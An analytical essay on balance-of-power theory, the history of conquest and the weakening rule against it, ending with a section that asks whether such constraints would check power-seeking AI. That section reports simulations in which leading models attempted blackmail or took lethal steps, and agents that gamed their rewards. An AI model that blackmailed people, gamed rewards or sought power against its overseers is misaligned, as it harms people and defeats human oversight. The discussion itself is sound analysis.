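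### Balance and domination outside modern Europe

Scholars developed balancing theory from the history of modern Europe, so European cases are a weak test of whether it applies everywhere. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) uses eight case studies from other state systems, covering more than 2,000 years. The cases include Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek cities and Persia, the rise of Rome, ancient India and China, the Americas before and after European conquest, and East Asia between 1300 and 1900. The results were inconsistent with any general tendency towards balance.

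In the companion book, Kaufman and colleagues count an action as balancing only if it aimed to check a state that might dominate the whole system. They count an alliance with that state against a local enemy as bandwagoning. They count a system as dominated when one state controlled most of it, even if some peoples on its borders remained free.

By these standards, states often tried to balance, but their efforts tended to fail. In 853 BC, for example, a coalition of about a dozen kings seems to have stopped the Assyrian army at Qarqar in Syria. The alliance broke up within about twelve years, and in 663 BC an Assyrian army sacked Thebes in Egypt. The Babylonians and Medes destroyed Assyria near the end of that century. In East Asia, China's neighbours mostly did not ally against it, although it was far stronger than Korea, Vietnam or Japan for most of the period. David Kang attributes this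 partly to trade and to shared ideas about China's rank.

The case studies might exaggerate how common domination is, because great empires leave more records than failed ones. The book's last chapter therefore uses a much larger dataset, which classifies international systems by their number of leading powers in each decade. A blog review, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008), reports that systems were balanced "only about half of the time". That figure measures time, not how often would-be conquerors succeeded. Ten failed bids in a century of balance add no decades of domination, but a single conquest adds thirty if the empire then lasts three centuries.

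Wohlforth and colleagues think two factors outside the usual theory best explain the difference between balanced and dominated systems. One is whether the leading state could govern what it conquered well enough to draw taxes and soldiers from it. The other is whether new powers could enter the system from outside. Water could hinder conquest, but a state with better organisation could overcome it. Persia failed to conquer mainland Greece partly because its forces had to cross or go round the Aegean, but Rome later used the whole Mediterranean as a supply route.

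Daniel Nexon, who reviewed this book and three others on the subject, concluded that the strong forms of the theory "cannot survive the combined weight of arguments and evidence". Nexon's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009) leaves open a weaker version, in which states tend to balance but do not necessarily produce a balance. That seems to be the most the evidence supports, and it is too weak to justify confidence that rivals will stop a particular power-seeking state.

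### Land powers and sea powers

The theory fits the record better within Europe. Jack Levy and William Thompson studied the alliances of the European great powers since 1495 to see when two or more combined against the strongest. In *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing* (2007), they report that great powers systematically balanced against a land power that approached dominance of Europe, but not against weaker leaders. In their earlier work, the threshold was about a third of the great powers' military capabilities. By the arithmetic above, a coalition formed at that point needs just over half of the remaining power to outweigh the leader, so European states usually reacted while a coalition could still succeed without every state joining.

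Great powers reacted very differently to the leading sea power. Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that opposing coalitions were much rarer in the global maritime system. As naval power became more concentrated in one state, they became fewer and smaller, and other great powers were more likely to ally with the leader than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because a state with a great navy mostly wants access to markets and has little ability to march on another great power's capital.

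That explanation is plausible for the great powers. But balancing did not protect Bengal, which the East India Company conquered while Britain's European rivals were mainly worried about territory in Europe. Balancing protects states that are strong enough to take part in it, and a state that gains power through trade, finance and distant colonies may become very powerful before other states form a coalition against it.

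### How Qin conquered China

Between 656 and 221 BC, China consisted of many independent states that made alliances, exchanged envoys and fought each other. For more than three centuries, this system behaved much as Waltz's theory predicts. Hui's *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* describes how one state after another sought domination and was defeated or exhausted itself. Chu's rivals checked it in 656 and 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506 but then overextended itself, and a neighbour conquered Wu. When Wei attacked two other states in the mid-fourth century, Qi intervened and defeated it each time.

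Qin, in the far west, was one of the weaker great powers. In 356 BC it began reforms that other states had tried less thoroughly. It replaced nobles with officials chosen on merit, and its administration reached down to individual households. It granted land to every registered man and taxed most of what he produced above subsistence. It conscripted its men and gave soldiers land and honours for victories. Before the reforms, Qin had started 11 of the 161 wars involving great powers. From 356 to 221 BC it started 51 of 95, and it won 47 of those.

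These 51 wars drew only eight allied responses. Qin defeated or broke up five of the alliances, and the other three beat it, but not decisively. The other six states knew the argument for uniting, which was called *hezong*. But in 27 of the 95 wars the six attacked one another, and Qin often invaded a state that was already fighting someone else. Until 288 BC, Qi also looked at least as dangerous as Qin. In 284 BC, Qin joined a large alliance that crushed Qi, removing Qin's strongest rival.

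Qin worked hard to keep its opponents from uniting. In 312 BC it offered the king of Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon an alliance with Qi. He accepted, but Qin gave him only 6 *li*. When Zhao held out for two years against a Qin invasion, Qin bribed officials at Zhao's court to have the commander dismissed, and in 260 BC it destroyed Zhao's army. Qin also killed defeated soldiers in huge numbers so that their states could not recover.

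By 257 BC Qin held about half of the territory in the system, and the other six states together could no longer match it. Even so, in 247 BC an alliance under a single commander, a general from Wei, drove Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin then paid officials in Wei to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne, and the king removed him. No effective alliance followed. Qin conquered Han in 230 BC and the last of the six, Qi, in 221.

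The balance of power did not save any of the six states that Qin conquered. A rebellion by overtaxed and overworked subjects brought down Qin's own dynasty in 206 BC, but the Han dynasty soon rebuilt the unified empire, and the conquered states did not return.

### The coalitions against Napoleon

Europe's great powers also let France defeat them separately. Seven coalitions fought France between 1792 and 1815, and the first five failed. Prussia made peace in 1795 and stayed neutral for eleven years, so Austria and Russia fought without it in 1805. When Prussia went to war in 1806, Austria stayed out. Russia allied with France in 1807. By 1810 Napoleon controlled or was allied with most of the continent, and Hui thinks Europe was close to being conquered by a single state, as China had been.

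Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 changed this. He took about 600,000 men, roughly half from his allies, and lost most of them. Prussia changed sides early in 1813, and Austria joined the coalition that summer. In March 1814, at Chaumont, Britain, Austria, Prussia and Russia each agreed to keep 150,000 men in the field and to make no separate peace, and Britain promised another £5 million to help pay for the war. That agreement addressed the weakness that had ruined the earlier coalitions. Paris fell within the month, and the coalition defeated Napoleon again after his return in 1815.

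France lost everything it had conquered, so the constraint held, though only after more than twenty years of war and millions of deaths.

Hui gives several reasons why Napoleon failed where Qin succeeded. Qin could adapt methods that Chinese states had practised for centuries, and its early reforms alarmed few people because they resembled those of other states. Revolutionary France had to improvise, and a government that had executed its king was an obvious threat to other kings. Qin could also turn conquered states into prefectures because they already had working bureaucracies, whereas much of Europe was harder to administer from Paris.

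France's dependence on allies was perhaps its greatest weakness. Qin drew all 600,000 of the men it sent against Chu from its own population, but Napoleon needed Prussian and Austrian troops. He therefore could not destroy those states' capacity to fight, and both rebuilt their armies and used them against him. Britain made it easier for allies to desert France by paying France's enemies about £66 million in subsidies over the whole period. It could borrow at low interest rates because lenders trusted Parliament to repay.

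The political scientist John Vasquez argues that overexpansion, not balancing, defeated Napoleon. Hui answers that any state seeking to rule a whole system must eventually attack the neutrals and allies it has left alone, so what matters is whether they can still resist when it does. That seems right, and the two explanations are hard to separate. The Russian winter and long supply lines destroyed Napoleon's army, but France might have raised another if Prussia and Austria had stayed on its side.

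Hui gives less weight to geography, since China also had mountain ranges and great rivers. But none of Qin's targets was protected by a barrier like the English Channel and a fleet like the Royal Navy. Britain could lose every ally and survive to finance the next coalition. With only two cases that differ in so many ways, nobody can say which difference was decisive.

### Six failed bids for Europe

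In *The Precarious Balance* (1948), the German historian Ludwig Dehio described a series of six failed bids for mastery of Europe, by Charles V and Philip II of Spain, Louis XIV and Napoleon of France, and Wilhelm II and Hitler of Germany. He thought the balance survived because states on the edges of Europe or outside it, such as Britain, Russia and eventually the United States, kept joining the struggle.

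Six failures out of six sounds like strong evidence, but it leaves a wide range of possible success rates. Suppose that each bid had the same chance p of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that all six fail is (1 − p)⁶. The largest p that would still produce six failures at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05,

which gives p = 39%. A bid for mastery could therefore have had a better than one in three chance of success without the record being very surprising. If the true rate were 10%, six straight failures would happen 53% of the time.

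Hui counts five Chinese states that sought domination before Qin, one of them (Qi) in two separate periods, so China also had six failed bids. A Chinese scholar in 284 BC could have made Dehio's argument from an equally good record, but Qin conquered all the other states sixty-three years later.

The 39% upper bound assumes that the six European bids were independent, but they were not. Philip II inherited much of his power from his father, Charles V, and Hitler's war was in part an attempt to reverse the result of Wilhelm's. Counting each of these pairs as one bid leaves four bids and raises the upper bound to 53%. Coalitions also learned from earlier wars, and some of the same states fought in several of them. Britain fought Philip II (as England), Louis XIV, Napoleon and both German governments. If Britain's wealth and position defeated these bids, the six cases are closer to one piece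 of evidence about Britain than to six about balancing. A future bid in a system without such a state could go very differently.

The cases are also not a random sample. A successful bid for dominance would have ended the series. If Charles V had won, there might have been no independent France to produce Louis XIV or Napoleon, and nobody would have written a book about Europe's precarious balance. People who study a system because it stayed divided will find only failed bids, whatever the odds of success were. The list also omits rulers who held back because they feared a coalition would form against them.

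The choice of cases also depends on the historian. Brendan Simms, as quoted in Prospect's *The 500 year war*, continues the sequence to Stalin. According to P2P Foundation's *George Modelski on the Leadership Cycle*, the political scientist George Modelski studied many of the same wars and listed the world leaders that emerged from them as Portugal, the Netherlands, Britain twice and the United States. All were sea powers, as one would expect from Levy and Thompson's results. None ruled Europe, but several gained great power over much of the rest of the world, so a study of failed land empires leaves out some of the most successful power-seekers.

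### Whether starting wars pays

Most wars are not attempts to rule a whole system of states, and the states that start them win more often than they lose. Dan Reiter and Allan Stam, in *Democracies at War* (2002), examined wars between states since 1816. Excluding draws, dictatorships won 60% of the wars they started and 34% of those in which they were attacked. The figures were 58% and 40% for mixed regimes, and 93% and 63% for democracies. Reiter and Stam think that elected leaders choose their wars more carefully because voters punish defeat, and that democracies' soldiers fight better. Democracies started few wars, so the 93% is much less certain than the other figures.

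In *Beginners and Winners* (1994), Kevin Wang and James Lee Ray studied wars involving great powers since 1495. They found that states that started wars had a clearer advantage in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries than in the previous three. The repeated failure of attempts to dominate Europe therefore does not mean that aggression usually failed, especially in the later period.

These win rates don't show that attacking causes victory, because governments tend to start the wars they expect to win. They are also a poor guide to how much power an aggressor keeps. Napoleon beat Austria in 1805 and 1809, and Hitler's armies conquered Poland and France within a year, but both men later lost everything. A conqueror with a 60% chance of winning each war has only a 0.6% chance of winning ten in a row. At Qin's win rate of 92%, the chance is 43%. Real conquerors can survive some defeats, as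 Qin did, but a state that depends on unreliable allies can survive fewer.

A victory adds to a state's power only if the conquered territory yields more than it costs to hold. Suppose a province produces 100 a year and the garrison costs 15. A conqueror that can extract 30 of that 100 gains 15 a year to spend on the next war. One that can extract only 10 loses 5 a year, and every further conquest of the same kind makes it weaker. In the growth formula, profitable conquest raises b, the advantage from seeking power, and unprofitable conquest can make it negative.

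In *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), Peter Liberman found that ruthless conquerors could extract a great deal from industrial societies. He studied occupations including Germany's in western Europe, Japan's empire in East Asia and Soviet control of eastern Europe. Many writers have thought that modern economies are too complex to exploit by force, because workers can strike, slow down or flee. But industrial societies have more wealth above subsistence for an occupier to take, and their railways, police forces and tax offices help the occupier take it. Most people also comply when resistance brings prison or death and is unlikely to succeed.

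Occupied France is the clearest example. The economists Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White estimate that its payments to Germany exceeded a third of French output in 1941 and half in 1943. French officials collected much of the money. The payments helped Germany keep fighting, but they were not enough to offset the strength of the enemies it had made, and France recovered its independence in 1944.

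Liberman's evidence is strongest for short occupations. Some of what Germany took came from running down stocks and machinery, which no occupier can do for long. In eastern Europe, the Soviet Union seized factories and goods on a large scale after 1945, but by the 1970s it was selling its allies cheap oil to keep their governments stable. Valerie Bunce argued in 1985 that the region had turned from an asset into a burden. Stephen Brooks (1999) argued that conquest is less profitable when wealth depends on new ideas and on production spread across several countries, since an occupier cannot easily force people to invent things or foreign companies to stay. His argument applies best to the richest economies and much less to countries whose wealth lies in oil, minerals or farmland, which an invader can exploit with far less cooperation from the population.

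## The rule against conquest since 1945

A conqueror's gains also depend on whether other governments treat it as the new owner. Before 1928 they generally did. A state that claimed another had wronged it could lawfully go to war and keep any land it won, even if the claim was weak. The law professors Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro describe this right of conquest in *Outlawing war, it actually worked* (Gulf News, 2017) and argue that a widely mocked treaty ended it.

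The treaty was the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which 63 countries joined. *How Not to End War* (Glennon, 2017) quotes its two main articles, in which the members renounce war "as an instrument of national policy" and agree to settle every dispute by peaceful means. The pact did not mention self-defence, though US Secretary of State Frank Kellogg told the Senate that it left that right intact. It also made nobody responsible for enforcement. When Japan occupied Manchuria in 1931, Kellogg's successor, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise any change made in breach of the pact. The League of Nations took the same position, but Japan kept Manchuria until 1945.

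The United Nations Charter of 1945 restated the rule more broadly. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", so it covers small attacks as well as declared wars. Article 51 allows a state to defend itself against an armed attack and other states to help it.

### Enforcement without a world police

The mildest response to conquest is non-recognition, in which other governments keep treating the land as the victim's. Hathaway and Shapiro, replying to reviewers in *Roundtable XXI-15* (Jackson, Gorman and colleagues, 2019), explain that a conqueror whose title nobody accepts has trouble selling the land's resources abroad or even getting mail delivered there. Governments can add sanctions, which the old law of neutrality barred countries outside a war from imposing. They can also arm the victim, and in rare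 cases they fight for it.

The conqueror in the earlier example extracts 30 a year from a province and spends 15 on the garrison. If foreign buyers demand a one-third discount because the goods may be stolen, the conqueror takes only 20, and its profit falls from 15 to 5. Sanctions that cost the rest of its economy 10 a year then turn that profit into a loss of 5. That should deter a government that wants land for money, but one that wants it for glory or security may accept the loss.

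The UN Security Council can require all UN members to impose sanctions and can authorise them to use force. Either decision needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) can veto it. Each of the five can therefore block Council action against itself or an ally.

The drafters of the Charter accepted the veto for practical reasons. The League had suffered badly without the United States, and neither Stalin nor the US Senate was likely to agree to join an organisation that could order a war against their own country. Enforcing the rule against a great power would also have meant another world war. The rule still binds the five permanent members, and other countries can voluntarily sanction them or arm their victims. But compulsory enforcement is available only against weaker states, whereas Waltz expected the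 balance of power to constrain the strongest states most.

### How much conquest declined

For their book *The Internationalists* (2017), Hathaway and Shapiro compiled a list of more than 800 transfers of territory between states from 1816 to 2014 and identified those that involved force.

| Measure | 1816–1928 | After 1948 |
|---|---|---|
| Conquests per year | 1.21 | 0.26 |
| Land taken per year (sq km) | 295,486 | 14,950 |
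| Average land per conquest (sq km) | about 244,000 | about 57,500 |
| Yearly chance that an average state loses land | 1.33% | 0.17% |

Conquests became almost five times rarer and, on average, about four times smaller, so the land taken each year fell about twentyfold. If the yearly risk was constant within each period, an average state's chance of losing land at least once in 75 years fell from 63% to 12%.

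Other researchers found similar declines. In *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (2001), the political scientist Mark Zacher reported that roughly 80% of wars over territory before 1945 ended with land changing hands, compared with 30% of those between 1946 and 2000. Tanisha Fazal's *State Death* (2007) found that 66 of 207 states had ceased to exist since 1816, 50 of them through violence. Buffer states between two rivals, such as Poland, were especially vulnerable. Fazal found that violent state death almost stopped after 1945.

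However, a state can control another without moving a border. Fazal's *The Return of Conquest?* (2022) counts the American occupations of Afghanistan and Iraq as violent state deaths, although the United States wanted to replace their governments, not take their land. Glennon objects that Hathaway and Shapiro's definition leaves out many such cases, including Soviet domination of eastern Europe and American-backed coups in Iran and Guatemala. That objection matters here because these were all attempts to control other states. The data show that states stopped taking land on the old scale, but this doesn't establish that they sought less power.

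Glennon also points out that wars between 1930 and 2004 killed 21.5 million soldiers, about twice as many as wars between 1820 and 1929 did. But the Second World War accounts for 16.6 million of those 21.5 million deaths, and it began before the Charter existed.

The timing is a more serious problem for the pact. In *The False Dawn of International Law*, a review of the book in War on the Rocks, the political scientist Seva Gunitsky notes that states made 1.15 conquests a year between 1929 and 1948, hardly fewer than before. The sharp drop came twenty years after the treaty. Hathaway and Shapiro answer that the victors of 1945 undid nearly all the conquests made since 1928, including Manchuria and Ethiopia, which Japan and Italy had taken before the war in Europe began. The main exception was the land the Soviet Union kept. Gunitsky replies that the victors might have reversed the conquests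 simply because the conquerors lost. He seems right that the reversals can't show the pact caused the later peace, though the pact does help explain which borders the victors restored. *The Internationalists* also contains evidence of an earlier decline. According to *Trade, Statehood, and Conquest*, the area conquered had been falling since the 1890s and was back to its 1820s level by the 1920s.

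### Small seizures

Dan Altman, a political scientist at Georgia State University, thinks the usual account of the decline is wrong. *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) uses a new dataset that includes failed attempts and attempts to take very small pieces of land. It finds that attempts to conquer whole states became rare, but attempts to take parts of states remained far more common than earlier researchers had recognised. Altman's book *Taking Territory* covers 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), or about 1.6 a year.

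Before 1945, states that wanted land often started a war and occupied a large area. Since then, they have more often seized a small area and tried to avoid a war. Scholars call this a fait accompli, which NSI (2018), a research firm, defines as taking a limited gain without permission in the hope that the other side will relent. It differs from coercion because the attacker makes no demands, so it doesn't need the other side to believe its threats beforehand.

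The attacker's calculation depends on the size of the prize. Let V be the value of the land to its owner, q the chance that the owner could retake it, and W the cost of the war. The owner fights if

q × V > W.

If V is 10, q is 80% and W is 20, fighting would regain 8 on average but bring losses of 20, so the owner gives up the land. If V is 100 instead, the owner expects to regain 80 and fights. Attackers therefore choose places with few people and no garrison. But an owner who expects to lose one strip after another has a reason to fight for the first, and attackers sometimes misjudge this. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands, which had about 1,800 inhabitants, in April 1982, and Britain retook them within ten weeks. Altman finds that similar miscalculations started many of the wars since 1945.

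Altman's results are compatible with Hathaway and Shapiro's. If states made ten seizures in one decade, one of 500,000 square kilometres and nine of 100 each, and only the nine small ones in a later decade, the number of seizures would fall by 10% and the land taken by 99.8%. The Economist's analysis of Altman's data shows the same pattern. With small islands and unpopulated areas excluded, violent bids for territory fall over time from about one a year to almost none.

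*Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that many attempts at small seizures since 1945 came from officers who wanted to advance their careers by being seen to take territory. The land itself often does not explain these seizures. In such cases sanctions deter poorly, as corporate fines do, because most of the penalty falls on people other than the one who decides on the offence.

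### Why conquest declined

The main explanations for the decline in conquest since 1945 are the legal rule against it, nuclear weapons, American predominance and the falling economic value of land. All four changed within a few decades of each other, so the decline alone can't show which of them caused it, but each predicts a different pattern of exceptions.

Altman finds that seizures of small, empty, undefended places have not declined, and concludes that states avoid aggression likely to cause a war, not changes to borders as such. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the legal explanation, that states obey the rule for its own sake, because they should then have stopped making small seizures as well as large ones. It is weaker evidence against a milder version, because many of these places already had two claimants, and a government that seizes land it considers its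 own can tell itself that it is obeying the law.

Hathaway and Shapiro's best evidence is how governments react to conquest. When Russia annexed Crimea, other countries imposed sanctions on the ground that the annexation was illegal, not just a bad investment. The political scientist John Mueller replies in the same roundtable that the First World War had already turned people against war, and that the world would have ended up much the same without the pact. Hathaway and Shapiro accept that governments would probably have restricted war by some other treaty sooner or later, but their claim is about what this pact changed. Stimson cited it when he refused to recognise the conquest of Manchuria.

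Nuclear weapons are probably a large part of why the great powers have not fought each other directly. They explain less about the stable borders of Africa and Latin America, where almost no government has had such weapons. Most Latin American countries had settled their borders by the 1930s, and in 1964 African governments agreed to keep the ones they had inherited from colonial rule. Britain's nuclear weapons also did not stop Argentina from invading the Falklands in 1982. Nuclear weapons can even help a conqueror, by making other countries afraid to fight it.

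American predominance as an explanation for the decline in conquest fits the timing well. Fazal notes that Woodrow Wilson could easily champion territorial integrity because the United States had finished its own expansion, and later presidents mostly kept to that policy. David Carter and Scott Abramson found that states make more territorial claims when the leading powers are weak or distracted, as this explanation predicts. But the United States also tolerated seizures of territory by its partners, including Israel in 1967 and Turkey in Cyprus in 1974.

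The falling economic value of land does not seem to fully explain the decline of conquest. If it did, conquest should have declined gradually and lasted longest where wealth comes from natural resources. Jonathan Markowitz and co-authors found some support for this explanation, since countries that depend less on natural resources make fewer territorial claims. But conquest fell abruptly after 1948, and small oil states such as Qatar and Brunei have kept their independence even though conquering them would be very profitable. Something else has protected these states, though powerful allies may have done more than the law.

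The next decade may provide a better test of why large conquests have been rare since 1945. If the United States stops defending other countries' borders while nuclear weapons and modern economies remain, a return of large conquests would suggest that American power, or the law it supported, had been preventing them. It wouldn't show which mattered more, because a government that stops enforcing the rule usually weakens respect for it too.

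### Kuwait

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990 and declared it part of Iraq six days later. Together the two countries had about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves. The Security Council demanded that Iraq withdraw on the day of the invasion, imposed an embargo within four days and declared the annexation void on 9 August. Iraq could no longer legally export oil from either country, but it kept its troops in Kuwait.

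In November 1990 the UN Security Council authorised members to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January 1991. The Soviet Union voted in favour and China abstained. A coalition led by the United States began bombing in January and had driven the Iraqi army out by the end of February. Iraq had to pay $52.4 billion in compensation and made the last payment in 2022.

The rule against conquest held when Iraq seized Kuwait, and the occupation ended in less than seven months. Iraq gave back everything it had taken and suffered heavy losses as well, so the penalty clearly exceeded the gain. But Iraq had no Security Council veto, no nuclear weapons and no great power willing to protect it, and several strong countries cared a great deal about who controlled the oil.

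### Crimea

In late February 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia took over the parliament and other key sites in Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula with more than two million people. Ukrainian troops there hardly resisted. Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March, after a referendum held under occupation. The seizure fits Altman's description of a fait accompli, although Crimea was much larger and more populous than most of the places that states have taken this way.

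In 2014 Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution against the referendum in Crimea. The General Assembly, which cannot compel anyone, voted 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to affirm Ukraine's borders. The United States, the European Union and others imposed sanctions but gave Ukraine few weapons at first. Nearly every government still refuses to recognise the annexation. Russia nevertheless governs the peninsula and in 2018 opened a bridge to it.

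The constraint failed to protect Ukraine. The sanctions imposed economic costs on Russia but did not make it leave Crimea, and in 2022 the Russian army used the peninsula as a base for invading southern Ukraine. Hathaway and Shapiro called Crimea "the exception that proves the rule" because such seizures had become rare. Before 1928, states conquered land equal to about 11 Crimeas in an average year.

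### Ukraine since 2022

On 24 February 2022 Russia tried to take Kyiv and bring down the government. It failed within weeks, and in September it claimed to annex four more Ukrainian regions, none of which it fully controlled. Russia again vetoed Security Council action, but 143 members of the General Assembly condemned the annexations.

Other countries responded far more strongly to Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 than to its seizure of Crimea in 2014. They froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and allocated about €267 billion in aid to Ukraine in the first three years, according to Germany's Kiel Institute. Hundreds of thousands of Russian soldiers have been killed or wounded. The captured land seems unlikely to be worth these losses financially, yet Russia has continued, which suggests that its government is not motivated mainly by money. At the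 end of 2025, Russia held roughly a fifth of Ukraine, including Crimea.

Negotiations in late 2026 have mostly concerned how much more Ukraine should give up. Russia demands about 5,200 square kilometres of the eastern Donbas region that its army has failed to capture in nearly five years (The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Rejected Trump's Proposal to Revise the Borders of Donbas* (2026, in Russian)). In October the United States proposed making Donbas a demilitarised zone. Under the plan, Ukraine would give up joining NATO in return for investment and EU membership, and Russia would get sanctions relief (Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026)).

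Talks in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November produced a prisoner exchange but no ceasefire. *Day one in Abu Dhabi* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Russia still demanded the rest of the Donetsk region. President Zelensky said that Russia claimed to hold places Ukraine still controlled and that the Americans confirmed Ukraine's account (Vivdych, 2026, *Russia claimed in Abu Dhabi to hold Donbas land Ukraine controls*). The United States also suggested redrawing the boundaries of the Donetsk and Luhansk regions, which Zelensky called a new idea (The Irish Times, 2026, *Ukraine Donbas ask signals potential shift in Washington's negotiation tactics*), but Ukraine refused.

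The sanctions have also begun to weaken. On 9 October President Trump announced an agreement with President Putin to let Russian diesel back onto world markets, which Zelensky called unfair (the Ukrainian news site h.ua, 2026). In early December, by contrast, European governments were working on a "snapback", which reimposes sanctions automatically if a country breaks a deal (Nowakowsky, 2026, *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks*).

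Russia has so far failed to gain control of Ukraine, and Ukraine's army did more to prevent that than any court or council. But Russia still holds most of the territory it seized, and the United States, which has the most power to increase the penalties for the invasion, is offering to reduce them.

### Whether the rule survives

The United States has itself threatened other countries' territory. In 2025 Trump threatened to take Greenland and the Panama Canal by force and suggested the United States might own Gaza after its two million Palestinians had left. *Might Unmakes Right* (Hathaway and Shapiro, 2025) treats these statements as parts of a single attack on the ban on force, and its subtitle refers to the ban's "catastrophic collapse". In January 2026 Trump said he would not use force to take Greenland.

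That same month, American forces attacked Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Local authorities said at least 80 people were killed. An essay in The Greek Courier (2026) argues that the attack broke the Charter because drug trafficking is not an armed attack and so does not justify self-defence. The United States removed another country's ruler by force but annexed no land, so most datasets would not count this as conquest.

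China has mostly pressed its claims in smaller steps. In April 2025 its state media showed coast guard officers holding a flag on Sandy Cay, a disputed sandbank in the South China Sea. Philippine personnel landed days later with their own flag. Nobody lives there, and neither side wanted to fight over it.

The behaviour of the strongest countries matters more than the number of violations, because they control enforcement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a warning that three of the Security Council's five permanent members seemed willing to abandon the ban on force. An invasion can also make people in other countries more accepting of force. In an experiment by Deniz Aksoy and co-authors, Chinese participants prompted to think about the invasion of Ukraine were more likely to consider force against Taiwan morally justified.

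Fazal thinks the rule is crumbling but that the terms of a peace can limit the damage. In *Conquest Is Back* (2025) she warns that other powers may be tempted to seize territory if Russia keeps Ukrainian land, particularly if governments recognise the transfer. She thinks a frozen conflict without recognition would do less harm. She also thinks that an invasion of Donbas alone would have provoked a weaker response and weakened the rule more slowly but more surely. That fits Altman's evidence that attackers do best when they take too little to provoke a war.

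*The Price of Peace in Ukraine*, an essay from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, defends recognising Russia's territorial gains. It argues that borders have often changed by conquest since 1945, so the rule was never as strong as its defenders say, and that a new legal border could serve Ukraine's interests if Russia's partners and Ukraine's supporters both guaranteed it. The essay is right that the rule has many exceptions. But Russia has already broken several promises to respect Ukraine's borders, and recognition would give up a claim that other governments can maintain with little effort. The United States refused for half a century to recognise the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and all three regained their independence when the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991.

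## Whether these constraints would work on AI systems

The constraints that stopped power-seeking firms and states relied on some mix of five conditions. People inside the organisation, or allies it depended on, could turn against it, as cartel members did when they confessed and as Prussia and Austria did to Napoleon. The enforcer or coalition was stronger than the offender, as in Kuwait but not in Crimea. The enforcer or coalition also had time to act before the offender's gains became permanent, unlike Qin's last opponents. Someone could identify the party responsible, and that party feared losing something, such as money, liberty, customers or territory.

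Few successful constraints needed all five conditions. IBM's competitors weakened it without anyone proving an offence, and FTX's customers ruined it before any court acted. An acquisitive AI might likewise meet only some of the conditions. Whether the constraints would work depends heavily on the AI system, and people who disagree about the comparison with firms are often imagining different systems.

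### How an AI system could differ from a company

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, argues against using companies as a guide to AI. A company outperforms any individual at work that it can divide among many people, so Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had taken up the board game Go in 2010, it could have done little more than pick its best player, and the world champion would have won. The entry argues that corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse at it than their cleverest employee.

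Companies are also easy to constrain because of the people who run them. Managers think no faster than regulators, and courts can punish them personally. If managers had a rival's chief executive murdered, they would bear most of the legal risk while others shared the benefit. Even the people at a tobacco company would object to a plan that would kill everyone, including themselves. Every company also operates among other companies, governments and trading partners that are at least as capable as it is.

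Arbital contrasts this with a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Only some of the differences it lists apply to AI systems today.

| Difference from a company | Does it describe AI systems in 2026? |
|---|---|
| It can run as many copies as its computers allow | Yes, though people still own and supply the computers |
| It works faster than people | Yes for much writing, coding and analysis, but not for physical work |
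| It coordinates perfectly with its copies | Partly: copies share a model but may have different instructions and memories |
| It improves its own thinking | Partly: AI does much of its developers' programming and some of their research, but people decide what to train |
| It turns a short lead over rivals into an overwhelming one | No, hypothetical |
| It defeats everyone with new technology or manipulation | No, hypothetical |
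| It wants to eliminate all opposition | No, hypothetical |

Copying and speed already weaken the comparison between AI systems and companies. The comparison would fail completely for a system that could defeat everyone, because nobody could constrain it. The entry is therefore right that the record of companies can't show that a superintelligence would be harmless. But the entry assumes that such a system exists, so it isn't evidence that anyone will build one.

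### Whether AI systems would seek that much power

The paperclip maximizer's motive for seeking power is also disputed. Because power helps with almost any goal, many writers infer that capable AI systems will seek it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that nobody has justified this inference in the strong form that a catastrophe requires.

The claim that power would help agents with many different goals is weaker than the claim that many intelligent agents will pursue power, and the claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently is much stronger still. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if guaranteed to get away with it, because Thorstad also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

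Some writers defend the strongest claim by pointing to mistakes in training. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes will continue but points out that these were very simple systems. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a much more capable language model though no longer a leading one, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

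That exchange is evidence only of what a model says. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, cite simulations in which leading models facing conflicting goals sometimes attempted blackmail. In one extreme simulation, models took steps that would foreseeably have caused a person's death. A model can evidently give the right answer in conversation and still act badly. But harming one person in a contrived test is very different from trying to overpower humanity.

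Alexander Turner and co-authors proved in 2021 that, for most ways of assigning rewards to outcomes, the best plan tends to keep options open. For example, an agent might be able to shut down, which leads to one outcome, or keep running and choose among three others. If four different rewards are assigned to these outcomes in every possible order, shutting down gets the highest reward in a quarter of the arrangements. In the other three-quarters, the agent does better by staying on.

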